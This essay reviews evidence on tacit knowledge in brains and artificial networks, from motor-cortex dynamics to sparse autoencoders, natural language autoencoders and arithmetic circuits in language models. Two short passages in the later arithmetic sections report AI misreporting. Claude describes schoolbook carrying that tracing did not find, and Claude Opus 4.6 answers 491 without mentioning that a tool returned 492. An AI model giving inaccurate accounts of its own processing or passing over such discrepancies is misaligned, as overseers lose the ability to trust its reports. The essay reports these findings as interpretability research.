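where u is input from outside. The function f depends on how the neurons are connected. If this is right, a neuron may look tuned to direction only incidentally.

A pair of quantities, x and y, shows what such a system can do. Suppose that x pushes y up, and y pushes x down:

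dx/dt = −ωy and dy/dt = ωx

If x starts at 1 and y at 0, y rises to 1, falls to −1, and keeps alternating between the two. On a graph of y against x, the state moves anticlockwise around a circle. If x starts at −1 instead, y falls first, but the state still moves anticlockwise. So if y controls a muscle, the same rule produces opposite patterns of muscle activity from opposite starting points, and nothing in the system needs to represent the whole pattern in advance.

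Churchland and colleagues looked for rotations of this kind in four monkeys. The monkeys saw a target, waited for a signal and then reached, in some cases around barriers. The data comprised 469 neurons recorded one at a time and 364 recordings from implanted arrays, and each data set covered between 27 and 108 kinds of reach. The researchers reduced the activity in each data set to the six patterns that accounted for most of its variation, then searched these for the plane in which the state rotated most strongly.

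The neural state rotated in the same direction for all the reaches, even opposite ones and ones that curved in opposite ways. Its starting point depended on the neural activity while the monkey was waiting. A single plane captured 28% of the variance in the data on average, and two or three planes together captured 50–70%. Simulated neurons tuned to hand velocity showed no consistent rotations.

Neurons tuned to velocity should go through their patterns faster when the hand moves faster. In the two monkeys that made both slow and fast reaches on instruction, the rotations were larger but slightly slower for the fast reaches, at 8.8 radians per second instead of 9.8 in one monkey and 12.2 instead of 13.5 in the other. Churchland and colleagues could reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle almost perfectly by adding two rotations whose frequencies stayed the same for every reach, varying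 only their sizes and starting points.

If this account is right, motor cortex is a good candidate for tacit know-how. The activity before a reach may well represent the coming movement, but the rule that turns that activity into a sequence of muscle commands would lie in the connections, like the carrying rule in the calculator. A researcher could list the population's state for every target and every moment of the reach, but the list would not contain f.

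### Circles from simpler causes

The Duke neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, who helped to develop brain–computer interfaces, was among those who thought the rotations showed much less. In *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) reanalyzed one of the 2012 data sets, with 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach. When they sorted the neurons by when each one's firing rate peaked, the order was roughly the same for every reach, so a wave of activity seemed to run through the population.

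Neurons that peak one after another are enough to produce circles. If one neuron's rate follows a cosine and another's a sine, the second peaks a quarter of a cycle after the first, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Lebedev and colleagues simulated 218 neurons that peaked one millisecond apart, with peak heights chosen at random for each reach. The neurons had no tuning and did not influence each other. The 2012 method found rotations in them once the simulated activity started earlier in some reaches than in others. It found none when all the neurons peaked together.

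They also used ordinary regression to turn the monkey's data into a figure of eight, and remarked that nobody would take that figure for a mechanism. Neurons could fire in a fixed order because they drive each other, but also because they share an input or belong to successive stages of processing.

Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, had already found that 200 simulated neurons tuned to velocity also produced rotations when some responded earlier than others. To test whether such delays or a dynamical system better explained the monkeys' rotations, they shuffled which response belonged to which reach, separately for each neuron, while keeping the overall correlations between neurons nearly the same. Rotations that come only from delays should survive this, because each neuron keeps its delay, but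 rotations that depend on the neurons' joint starting state for each reach should not. The tuned neurons' rotations survived the shuffling, while those of the monkeys' neurons and of a simulated dynamical system did not.

Lebedev and colleagues were not persuaded, as they suspected that some shuffles had left data that the method for finding rotations could not handle. Other researchers accept the rotations but doubt that they come from connections within the motor cortex. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports rotations in the somatosensory cortex too, which receives signals about touch and the position of the limbs. In its simulations, a network that controlled an arm had rotating activity even without connections among its own units, because signals returned to it from the arm. The know-how could then be spread over the brain, the spinal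 cord and the arm. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* reports that rotations are much weaker during grasping than during reaching.

In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025), Emily Oby, Alan Degenhart and colleagues connected monkeys' motor cortex to a computer so that neural activity moved a cursor. They identified the sequence of states that the activity naturally went through, then rewarded the monkeys for producing it in reverse. The monkeys could not do it. If the order had merely reflected the timing of some input, or a habit the monkeys could drop, we might expect them to have made some progress. In *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, Orsborn (2025) concludes more cautiously that these patterns cannot change rapidly, which leaves open whether months of practice could alter them.

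This is the best evidence here that fixed machinery shapes the activity of a population, but it is not yet evidence of knowledge, since a pendulum's motion is constrained too. To count as know-how, the dynamics would have to produce the right muscle activity for a reach, and the main evidence that they do is still the fit to muscle recordings.

The tuning and dynamics accounts may also be compatible. Michaels and colleagues trained a network of 200 units to produce reaches. Many of its units looked tuned to direction, and the population vector could recover the direction of the reach, although the units' preferred directions kept changing during the movement. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* instead describes a model whose connections are based on the neurons' tuning. The model is a dynamical system, and movement properties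 can still be decoded from it. So a description of movement can be true of a population without including the rule by which the population works.

### How much a stimulus can explain

Fetz expected descriptions to work better in sensory areas. Researchers there can test this by asking how much of a neuron's activity a model predicts. The usual measure is explained variance:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

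Suppose a neuron fires 4, 8 and 12 spikes in response to three images, and a model predicts 6, 8 and 10. The mean response is 8 spikes, so the squared deviations from the mean are 16, 0 and 16, which add up to 32. The model's squared errors are 4, 0 and 4, which add up to 8. The model therefore explains 1 − 8/32, or 75%, of the variance.

No stimulus model can explain all the variance in a neuron's responses if they differ each time the same image is shown. The noise ceiling is the most that a perfect stimulus model could explain. If the variance due to differences between images is 8, and the variance between repetitions of the same image is 12, the ceiling is 8/20, or 40%. A model that explains 20% of the total variance has then explained half of what it could. Averaging over ten repetitions reduces the variance between repetitions to 1.2 and raises the ceiling to 87%. Averaging reduces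 the variation that does not depend on the image, which researchers call "noise" whether it is random or not, but it does not make the neuron's individual responses more predictable.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated in 2005 that researchers understood only about 15% of how the primary visual cortex, V1, works. They multiplied two rough figures. Models at the time explained perhaps 30–40% of the variance in the activity of the neurons researchers had studied, and those neurons represented perhaps 40% of the V1 population. The second figure was largely a judgement about electrodes, which tend to pick up large and very active neurons.

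Models have improved a lot since then. In 2019, Santiago Cadena and colleagues used the activations of an artificial network trained to classify photographs to predict responses in monkeys' V1 to natural images. Their model explained about half of the variance not due to noise, far more than a model with a single filter for each neuron. In 2025, Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published a model of the mouse visual cortex, trained on responses to natural films, that could also predict responses to quite different stimuli, such as fields of moving dots. Its inputs included the animal's eye movements, pupil size and running, as well as the film.

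Tacit knowledge also shapes the responses that stimulus models can predict, so the remaining variance is not a measure of it. The 85% that Olshausen and Field could not account for mostly reflected stimulus codes that had not been worked out, unmeasured variables and unsampled neurons.

### Neurons that respond to combinations

Some neurons are hard to describe even when the experimenter knows every relevant variable. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues showed this in 2013 with recordings from the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in planning and memory. Monkeys saw two objects in succession and then did one of two memory tasks. With four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks, there were 24 conditions. Many neurons had "mixed selectivity", meaning that they responded to combinations of object, place in the sequence and task. For instance,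 a neuron might respond to an object only when it came second and only in one of the tasks.

Such responses look messy but can be useful. Let x₁ be 1 if the monkey has seen a certain object and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 for one task and 0 for the other. Suppose that the monkey should respond if exactly one of these is 1, as with the staircase light. No weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ followed by a threshold will do this. If a third neuron fires only when both are 1, the sum

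x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

gives the right answer in all four cases. *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System* makes a similar point about motor cortex, where mixed selectivity may help to explain why simple decoders work although individual neurons behave so differently.

Rigotti and colleagues found that the mixed responses mattered for performance. When the monkeys made mistakes, the researchers could still decode which objects they had seen, but the part of the activity that depended on combinations had shrunk. This left the information about the objects in a form that supported fewer different responses.

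This code lacks convenient names, but it isn't tacit knowledge, because a table with 24 rows would completely describe each neuron's average response. Baker and colleagues would say that the mixed neurons put information into a usable format. The rule for the task might still be tacit in the weights used to read out their activity, such as the −2 in the sum above, but the recordings did not include those weights.

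### Movement in the visual cortex

Other neurons vary for reasons unrelated to the experimenter's stimulus. In 2019, Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues recorded from more than 10,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice. Much of the activity continued in the dark, and whisking, sniffing and other small facial movements, captured on video, predicted a substantial part of it. When the mice saw images, their responses added to this activity, largely in separate dimensions, so a decoder could identify the image without much interference from the movements.

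A model based only on images would have treated all of this as noise because it left out the animal's movements, much of which a camera could record. Movements may not explain as much neural activity in every animal. In 2023, Bharath Talluri, Hendrikje Nienborg and colleagues reported that movements had very little effect on activity in the visual cortex of macaques after accounting for how eye movements changed the image on the retina.

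The International Brain Laboratory extended such recordings to nearly the whole mouse brain. Its 2025 map combines data from 139 mice in 12 laboratories and covers 279 brain areas. The probes picked up about 620,000 units, of which some 75,000 passed strict tests for being single neurons. The mice turned a wheel to move a striped patch from the left or right of a screen to the centre. Activity related to the patch appeared briefly in visual areas and later in a limited set of others. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to the reward were also widespread. A list of preferred stimuli would therefore be a poor starting point for describing activity in most of the brain.

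For dozens of trials at a time, the patch appeared on one side in 80% of trials, and then the favoured side switched without warning. The mice behaved as if they knew which side was likelier, particularly when the patch was too faint to see. The laboratory could decode an estimate of the likelier side from activity in many brain areas, including some early visual ones, before the patch appeared. This suggests that the knowledge was not just tacit, unlike the elevator's representation of whether it was Monday.

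A simple formula described the mice's estimate well. If p is the estimated chance of "left", and a is 1 after a choice of left and 0 after a choice of right, then

new p = p + α(a − p)

With α at 0.2, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after the mouse chooses left once and to 0.68 after it chooses left again. The estimate therefore depends on the mouse's past choices, not on anything on the screen. An internal state seems to correspond to the estimate, which makes it a candidate for explicit representation, though decoding alone can't show that the mouse uses that state. The formula for updating the estimate is a better candidate for tacit representation. Nobody has reported a state that represents the formula, but the recordings weren't designed to find one.

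### Codes that drift

A description of the stimuli a neuron responds to can also become inaccurate over time. In 2017, Laura Driscoll and colleagues followed neurons in the parietal cortex of mice that ran through a virtual maze. Over several weeks, many of the neurons stopped responding or began responding to a different part of the maze, while the mice still performed well. In 2021, Carl Schoonover, Andrew Fink and colleagues found an even larger change in the piriform cortex, which processes smells. A decoder they trained on neural activity from the first day could identify odours that day, but did little better than chance a month later. Responses changed more slowly if the mice smelled the odours every day.

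Some drift may be harmless. Suppose a later stage of the brain responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates. If an odour produces rates of 10 and 2 in one month and 4 and 8 in the next, both neurons' responses have changed but the sum is still 12. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) proposes a framework in which a computation can stay stable while the neurons that carry it out drift. But if the piriform recordings are representative, a fixed sum over those neurons would soon stop working, so later stages would have to adjust their connections or rely on something else.

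Stimulus descriptions go out of date as neurons' responses drift, but someone who measured the neurons again each week could keep them accurate. Drift does make it harder to say what the animal has retained. It cannot be a fixed list of which neuron stands for what, but it could be a set of relations between neurons, or connections that keep adjusting to one another. Either of these might be tacit, but the recordings show only that the individual responses changed.

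### Brette's case against codes

Researchers describe the neurons in all of these findings as coding for something. In his 2019 paper "Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?", the neuroscientist Romain Brette argued that this metaphor is the problem, and he gave three main reasons.

A tuning curve holds only under the conditions of the experiment. A neuron in V1 may fire at different rates for a vertical and a tilted bar, but its rate also depends on contrast. An experimenter who holds contrast constant can work out the angle from the rate. The brain can't do this from the rate alone, because a difference in contrast could also have changed it.

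The rates of several neurons together can identify a stimulus even when each neuron's rate is ambiguous. Suppose a vertical bar produces rates of 20 and 10 in two neurons, a tilted bar produces 10 and 20, and halving the contrast halves all of these rates. A rate of 10 in the first neuron could then come from either bar, but the ratio between the neurons is 2 to 1 for the vertical bar and 1 to 2 for the tilted one, whatever the contrast. This works well when only angle and contrast vary. Brette could fairly answer that natural scenes vary in far more ways, and that researchers have rarely shown that the ratio, or its equivalent, stays reliable across all of them.

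His second reason is that a code means something only to someone who knows what it stands for. The experimenter can match spikes to stimuli after seeing both, but the brain has only the spikes. Brette concluded that perception must instead build knowledge from relations between sensory signals and the animal's own actions, which he thought codes were too unstructured to represent.

Dennett's account of know-how suggests that the key could be tacit. Neurons that receive signals from V1 need no explicit key if their connections make them respond appropriately to a vertical bar, just as the calculator's units respond correctly to a carried 1. This doesn't explain how the connections came to be appropriate, which interested Brette most.

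Finally, Brette argued that codes have the wrong causal structure. A firing rate is an average that an experimenter calculates over time or over many trials. But neurons act on each other through individual spikes, each at a particular moment, in a system where effects feed back on their causes. The robot cricket, which steers by the timing of single spikes, supports his argument.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from stimulating area MT while monkeys judge the direction of moving dots. In experiments that William Newsome's group began publishing in 1990, a weak current through a cluster of neurons that preferred one direction made the monkeys choose that direction more often. Brette is right that a tuning curve by itself doesn't establish a cause, but in this case the description in terms of stimuli also correctly predicted how activating the neurons would change the monkeys'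 choices.

His argument is about what stimulus descriptions can explain, and it would apply even if the brain contained no tacit knowledge. But his alternative, a system of neurons that affect each other through timed spikes, readily allows for tacit knowledge.

### Describing a response with a picture

A neuron may respond to a visual feature for which there is no word. In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used synthesized images to describe such neurons in macaque V4, an area in the middle of the visual pathway. They fitted an artificial network to predict how the neurons at each recording site responded to photographs and other images. They then started from a random image and repeatedly changed its pixels to raise the predicted response. When they showed the resulting images to the monkeys, a typical site responded about 39% more strongly than it had to any of the natural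 images.

The images were swirls and textures that are hard to put into words. Edgar Walker, Tolias and colleagues used a similar method in mouse V1 in the same year. Many of the images that excited these neurons most had corners, checks or curved strokes, although textbooks describe V1 neurons as detectors of edges and bars.

These results show that a stimulus code can be quite definite even when it is hard to name, so the lack of a good label is not enough to infer tacit knowledge. But the image that most strongly excites a neuron only partly describes its code. It shows one peak of a function over all possible images, and two neurons with the same peak could respond differently to all the others. The full description is the fitted network, which has many thousands of weights and needs explaining too.

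### What a matching network can tell us

Because artificial networks predict neural responses so well, some researchers treat them as models of how the brain works. Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin objected in 2023 that this often gets the logic backwards. A network that works the way the brain does should predict the brain's activity, but a network that predicts the activity may work differently, just as the doorbell with two buttons can work with either of two sets of weights.

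A network can predict the activity of neurons without encoding the same features they do. Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that image classifiers rely heavily on texture, whereas people rely on shape. Texture and shape are correlated in photographs, since things with fur tend to be shaped like animals. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues pointed out that a network could therefore score well on a benchmark by using texture to predict neurons that respond to shape. Experiments that vary shape and texture separately can detect this, but most benchmarks use ordinary images.

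In 2024, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner found that networks whose activity varied in more independent ways tended to predict the visual cortex better. This may reflect a real similarity, since the cortex's activity also varies in many ways. But more varied activations also make it easier to fit a weighted sum of them to each neuron's activity, so the better predictions could partly result from the fitting.

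Comparisons between artificial networks and brains usually use activations and firing rates, so two systems could match closely even if their connections embody different know-how. Silencing corresponding parts of both systems, or training both on something new, would be a better test. Both interventions are much easier in an artificial network than in a brain.

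## How far input features account for artificial networks

Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network, switch off any part of it, and run it again on the same input. So if descriptions of inputs don't fully account for the network, noise and missing recordings cannot be the reason. Most recent work concerns large language models such as Claude, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one.

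### Splitting activations into features

At each point in a text, one layer of a language model has a list of activations, h, which may contain thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder turns h into a much longer list of feature activations, z, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from these:

z = f(Eh + c)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

E contains weights, b and c are constants, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. Each d is the direction that belongs to one feature. In the version that Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, describe, training minimises

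‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first part of the loss penalises bad reconstructions and the second penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to use few features at a time. Suppose h has only two units, both at 1. Features pointing along (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild this with activations of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing along (0.71, 0.71) needs an activation of only 1.41. If the two units are often active together, training will therefore tend to give the combination its own feature.

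Many features mean something to people, although nothing in the formula rewards this. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in 2024, described millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures.

### What the features leave out

Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how much of the variance in h it explains, and the scores are often above 99%. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these scores can be badly misleading. In many language models, a few units take very large values at certain tokens, so most of the variance lies along one direction. If that direction accounts for 99% of the variance, an autoencoder that reconstructs it perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variance would still score 99.7%.

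Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for the model Qwen-2.5-7B scored 99.96%, but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models they tested, the unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%. These autoencoders were fairly small, with four times as many features as the layer had dimensions, and larger ones might do better.

A neuroscientist who explains 70% of a neuron's variance can suspect that much of the rest is noise. A language model has no such noise, because the same text produces the same activations. The part of those activations that an autoencoder fails to express as a sum of a few features therefore depends on the text as much as the rest does, so it can't be identified with tacit knowledge either.

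### Whether two autoencoders agree

Autoencoders trained on the same network can find different features when they start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared two such autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of the model Llama 3 8B, and found that only 30% of the features appeared in both. If features were the network's real parts, the autoencoders should have found the same ones. They concluded that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

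Later results are more encouraging but vary a lot. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the older model GPT-2 and found that a feature from one reappeared in another about 75% of the time on average. They counted two features as the same if the angle between their directions was at most about 45° (a cosine of at least 0.7). Agreement also depends on how many features the autoencoder has. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92% of features recurred in a second run when the autoencoder had 512 of them, but only 55% did when it had 32,768.

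Most of Gerasimov and colleagues' features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones had little effect on the model's predictions, and their labels mostly referred to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Together, however, the unstable features from one run covered much the same part of the activation space as those from another. Similarly, two surveyors can correctly describe the same plane using different directions, with one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west.

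Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's features by how much removing them worsened the model's predictions. Of the top 50, 47 had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The cause was again the dominant direction, which each autoencoder had built from a different set of features. Those features made up only about 1% of the total, so this result is compatible with the previous finding, even though it seems to contradict it. After they removed the dominant direction before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 recurred in the affected models, while agreement over all features stayed between 44% and 68%.

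A researcher who finds a feature for some property has good reason to think the network's activations carry information about that property. Concluding that the network processes the feature as a unit is riskier, particularly if the feature has appeared in only one run.

### Labels from inputs

The features that autoencoders produce are directions without labels. To label one, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most strongly and prompt a language model to describe what those passages have in common. They then test the label by checking whether it predicts the feature's activations on new text, or whether text written to fit the label activates the feature.

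A feature's label can be tested by using it to predict the feature's activations or to produce text that activates the feature, and the two tests can give quite different results. Han and colleagues tested 120 features from three language models. The accuracy of standard labels was between 0.52 and 0.70 for predicting activations, depending on the layer, but between 0.09 and 0.75 for producing activating text. One feature was labelled as responding to English contractions with "n't", but it responded to "can't" and not to "won't" or "don't". In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a feature labelled as detecting third-person singular verbs turned out to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles.

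Such labels are too broad because their writers see only text that activates the feature, not similar text that doesn't. Han and colleagues had a language model propose several labels, write test sentences for each and revise the labels based on the results. This raised the scores for producing activating text to between 0.23 and 0.97. So part of the problem is careless description, which more work can fix.

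Other features may have no good label. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, asked three experts to judge the labels of 16,384 features from the model Gemma-2-9B. Between 45% and 51% of the features counted as well explained. Most of the others activated on passages with no clear pattern. But each expert gave final judgements by hand on only about 90 features, and a simple program extended these to the other 16,000 or so. The percentages are rough because the program agreed poorly with a set of more careful judgements.

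Two features from that study are hard to describe for a different reason. The first responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state". The second responded only to "state". The label "words that begin with 'sta', except 'state'" would accurately describe what the first feature responded to, but the exception makes sense only to someone who knows about the second. The exception probably reflects how the autoencoder divided these words among its features, and may not correspond to anything in the language model.

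### Labels from outputs

A feature also affects what the model writes. In a paper presented in 2025, Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared ordinary labels with ones based on these effects. They obtained the new labels both by checking which tokens a feature's direction favours when the model's final weights convert it into predictions, and by amplifying the feature to see which tokens became more likely.

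Labels based on inputs were better for predicting what would activate a feature, while labels based on outputs were better for predicting how the model's text would change if someone turned the feature up. Labels that combined the two did best overall. Similarly, only a description of unit B's effect on the output could distinguish the staircase light from the doorbell.

A feature's input label can accurately describe what activates the feature but leave out what the feature does. An output label supplies some of this information, but it averages over many contexts, and a feature could promote a word in one context and suppress it in another.

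### Describing activations in sentences

Some researchers have replaced fixed lists of features with written descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two modified copies of the language model being studied. One copy receives a list of activations and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other tries to rebuild the activations from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. In three versions of Claude, the reconstructions recovered between 60% and 80% of the variance in the activations.

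The paragraphs can contain information useful for controlling a model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the paragraph describing the model's activations at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the paragraph to be about a mouse, converted the old and new versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with a word such as "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

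The descriptions also contain many false statements. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how far accurate reconstruction guarantees that the descriptions are true. Before the main training, the researchers taught a pair built on Qwen2.5-7B to write descriptions that were almost entirely false. After the main training, this pair recovered 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a pair that started from sensible descriptions. Over 99% of the first pair's claims about the text were still implausible. Its descriptions usually quoted the last word correctly, which may have been enough to rebuild much of the activation.

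In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that this weakness is inherent in the method. For the second copy to rebuild an activation, the description only has to identify it, much as "the word after 'dog' in this dictionary" identifies a word without giving its meaning. They prefer explanations that researchers test independently, by changing the state and checking the effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran some tests of this kind, and recommend reading the descriptions for their themes instead of relying on individual claims.

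Despite these faults, the descriptions can contain information that the model does not report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the model Qwen3-8B to guess when a book was written, the age of a blog's author and the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, its guesses were better when it read descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself. This resembles the typists who know where the keys are only when they type. (The program that writes the descriptions is also a language model, so it may have worked out some of the answers itself.)

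Another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests bears more directly on tacit knowledge. They gave the model a misleading hint and asked whether the hint caused its wrong answer, meaning that the model would have answered differently without it. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. That would make sense if the model's behavior in those circumstances depends largely on its weights.

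### How language models add

Arithmetic is a good case for comparing these methods because we know the right answers and several ways of reaching them. In the 2024 paper *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied models including Llama 3 8B. They found no general procedure for adding or multiplying. A fairly small number of units each responded to a simple pattern in the problem, such as the result lying between 150 and 180, or a number having a certain remainder when divided by 10. Each unit made the answers that fitted its pattern more likely. The right answer became the most likely because it fitted more of the active patterns than any other number. They called this a "bag of heuristics". Silencing the units whose patterns matched a problem reduced accuracy more than silencing other units.

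In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported what looks much more like a procedure, a method that three language models use for addition. They found that the models' activations for whole numbers from 0 to 99 roughly follow a helix. Part of the pattern grows steadily with the number, and other parts trace circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. The circle with a period of 10 is like a clock face with ten digits, 36° apart. The models add two numbers by adding their angles.

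For 36 + 59, the clock with ten digits has 36 at 216° and 59 at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, the same position as 180°, where the digit is 5. On the clock with a period of 100, each number takes up 3.6°, so 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. The sum is 342°, the position of 95. A small error on this clock could turn 95 into 94 or 96, but the clock with ten digits would rule those out.

A network doesn't store angles as such, but their sines and cosines, and it can combine these with an identity from trigonometry:

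cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's activations with values calculated from the fitted helix, the model could still do much of its arithmetic. They could not determine exactly how its layers turned the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum.

In a 2025 study, Anthropic traced the features involved when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=". Features in one path estimated the size of the result, adding a number near 36 to one near 60 to get a result near 92. In another path, a feature that was active when the two numbers ended in 6 and 9 activated a feature for results ending in 5. Exactly one of any ten consecutive whole numbers ends in 5, so if the rough estimate narrows the result to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95.

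When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as taught in schools. The tracing had found nothing like this. Claude was trained on many explanations of addition written by people, and its description fits how people add on paper. The catchers who misdescribed their gaze made a similar mistake when they reported what a ball does instead of what their eyes did.

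The three studies disagree less than they seem to. A unit that responds to results between 150 and 180 could get its information from the slow clock, and one that responds to last digits could use the clock with ten digits. Claude's two paths split the calculation in much the same way. It is still unclear whether a single mechanism adds the angles for all pairs of numbers, or whether many units each handle some of the pairs and only look like clocks when taken together.

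### Which parts of the sum are explicit

By Dennett's definition, the numbers and the answer are probably explicit. So are the estimate "about 92" and the final digit 5, if later parts of the model use these states to represent them. The evidence is good but not perfect. Anthropic traced the features in a substitute network it had trained to imitate Claude with more readable parts. Šekrst and Geld point out that such a tracing describes Claude only as well as the substitute imitates it, although experiments on Claude itself reduce this worry.

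Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a more recent case where an intermediate answer clearly matters. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculating tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Claude answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Features for "ends with 91" were already active while it read the problem. When it wrote its answer, it drew on this earlier result more than on the tool's. The model produced the earlier result at one point and read it at another, which is close to what Gallistel and King require of a symbol in memory.

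The rules for getting from one state to the next, however, appear to be tacit. Nothing in Claude is known to represent the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. One feature represents the two last digits, another represents the 5, and the fact is contained in the connection between them. The trigonometric identity is also tacit, if the models use it. Neither is hard to describe. A description of both features and the connection between them includes the addition rule, which the label "the numbers end in 6 and 9" leaves out.

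Claude can state the rule about carrying, so the rule is explicit in the everyday sense. But when Claude answers in one step, it apparently doesn't use that rule and relies instead on a method it can't state. If Claude writes out the sum column by column, it may well follow the rule, because it can then read the carried 1 from the page.

### Concepts from a chess program

Chess has many named concepts that researchers can look for in a network. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues tested whether these concepts could be linearly decoded from AlphaZero's activations. Many could, including whether a player is in check and how the two sides compare in material. Decoding alone does not show that AlphaZero uses this information. But AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so it cannot have picked up the concepts by copying people.

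In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack. They looked for directions in its activations that separated positions along its preferred line of play from positions along a worse line. They kept a direction only if it could be taught to a weaker version of AlphaZero, which had to choose better moves after training on positions that illustrated it. The direction also had to be more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

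Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried some new ones. All four did better on the new positions than they had at first. Four players are too few to rule out luck or practice, but the result suggests that people can learn a feature that has no name from examples. The grandmasters received no definitions of the concepts, so it is unclear whether they formed an explicit idea of each one or just became better at seeing the right move.

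AlphaZero's network works together with a search. To avoid this complication, a 2024 study by Erik Jenner and colleagues tested the network from another strong program, Leela Chess Zero, without any search. In puzzles with one clearly best continuation, a simple decoder could use the network's activations to identify the best move for its side on the turn after the current one, with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the activations for that later move's destination square also harmed the network's choice of first move more than disturbing those for most other squares. In 2025 Diogo Cruz reported that the same network processed information about moves up to seven ahead in some positions.

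The activity for a future move is a good candidate for explicit representation, because it can be decoded and it affects the choice of move. It can also be described in terms of inputs, since the network's only input is the current position. But that description would be a list of every position where the best line of play has the network making this move on its next turn, which would be useless to anyone who didn't already understand chess. "The move it expects to make next turn" is a much better description, although it refers to something that is not on the board.

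Jenner and colleagues also found a possible answer to Lewis Smith's question about knights. Attention heads in the network pass information between squares, and some of them mostly connect squares a knight's move apart. This pattern of connections embodies how knights move, so the network needs no feature that stands for the rule. A researcher can still describe what such a head does in a few words.

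### Taking the weights apart

The methods described so far start from activations and infer the rules that connect them. In 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed dividing up the weights directly instead, and tried this on very small networks. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes the aim as recovering the algorithms networks have learned "rather than annotating their internal representations".

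A layer's weights form a table W, with a row for each output and a column for each input. The method writes this table as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece consists of one direction that it reads from the input, v, and one that it writes to the output, u. For an input x, the piece multiplies u by the amount of v in x. Here is a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

output 1 = 3x₁ + x₂

output 2 = x₁ + 3x₂

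One way to divide it is into two pieces. The first reads the sum x₁ + x₂ and adds twice that sum to both outputs. The second reads the difference x₁ − x₂, adds it to output 1 and subtracts it from output 2.

| Input | From the sum piece | From the difference piece | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 8, 8 | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |
| 3, 1 | 8, 8 | 2, −2 | 10, 6 |

When the inputs are equal, removing the difference piece does not change the output. The layer could also be divided into one piece for each input, but then the input 2, 2 would need both pieces. The first division is better if equal inputs are common, because it usually needs fewer pieces, while the second is better if one input is usually zero.

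*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits a network's weights into pieces. The pieces must add up to the original weights and be simple, and as few as possible should be needed on any given input. Removing any combination of the unneeded pieces must not harm the output. The training procedure searches for the most damaging combinations, because a piece could otherwise seem unneeded when removing another one hides its effect.

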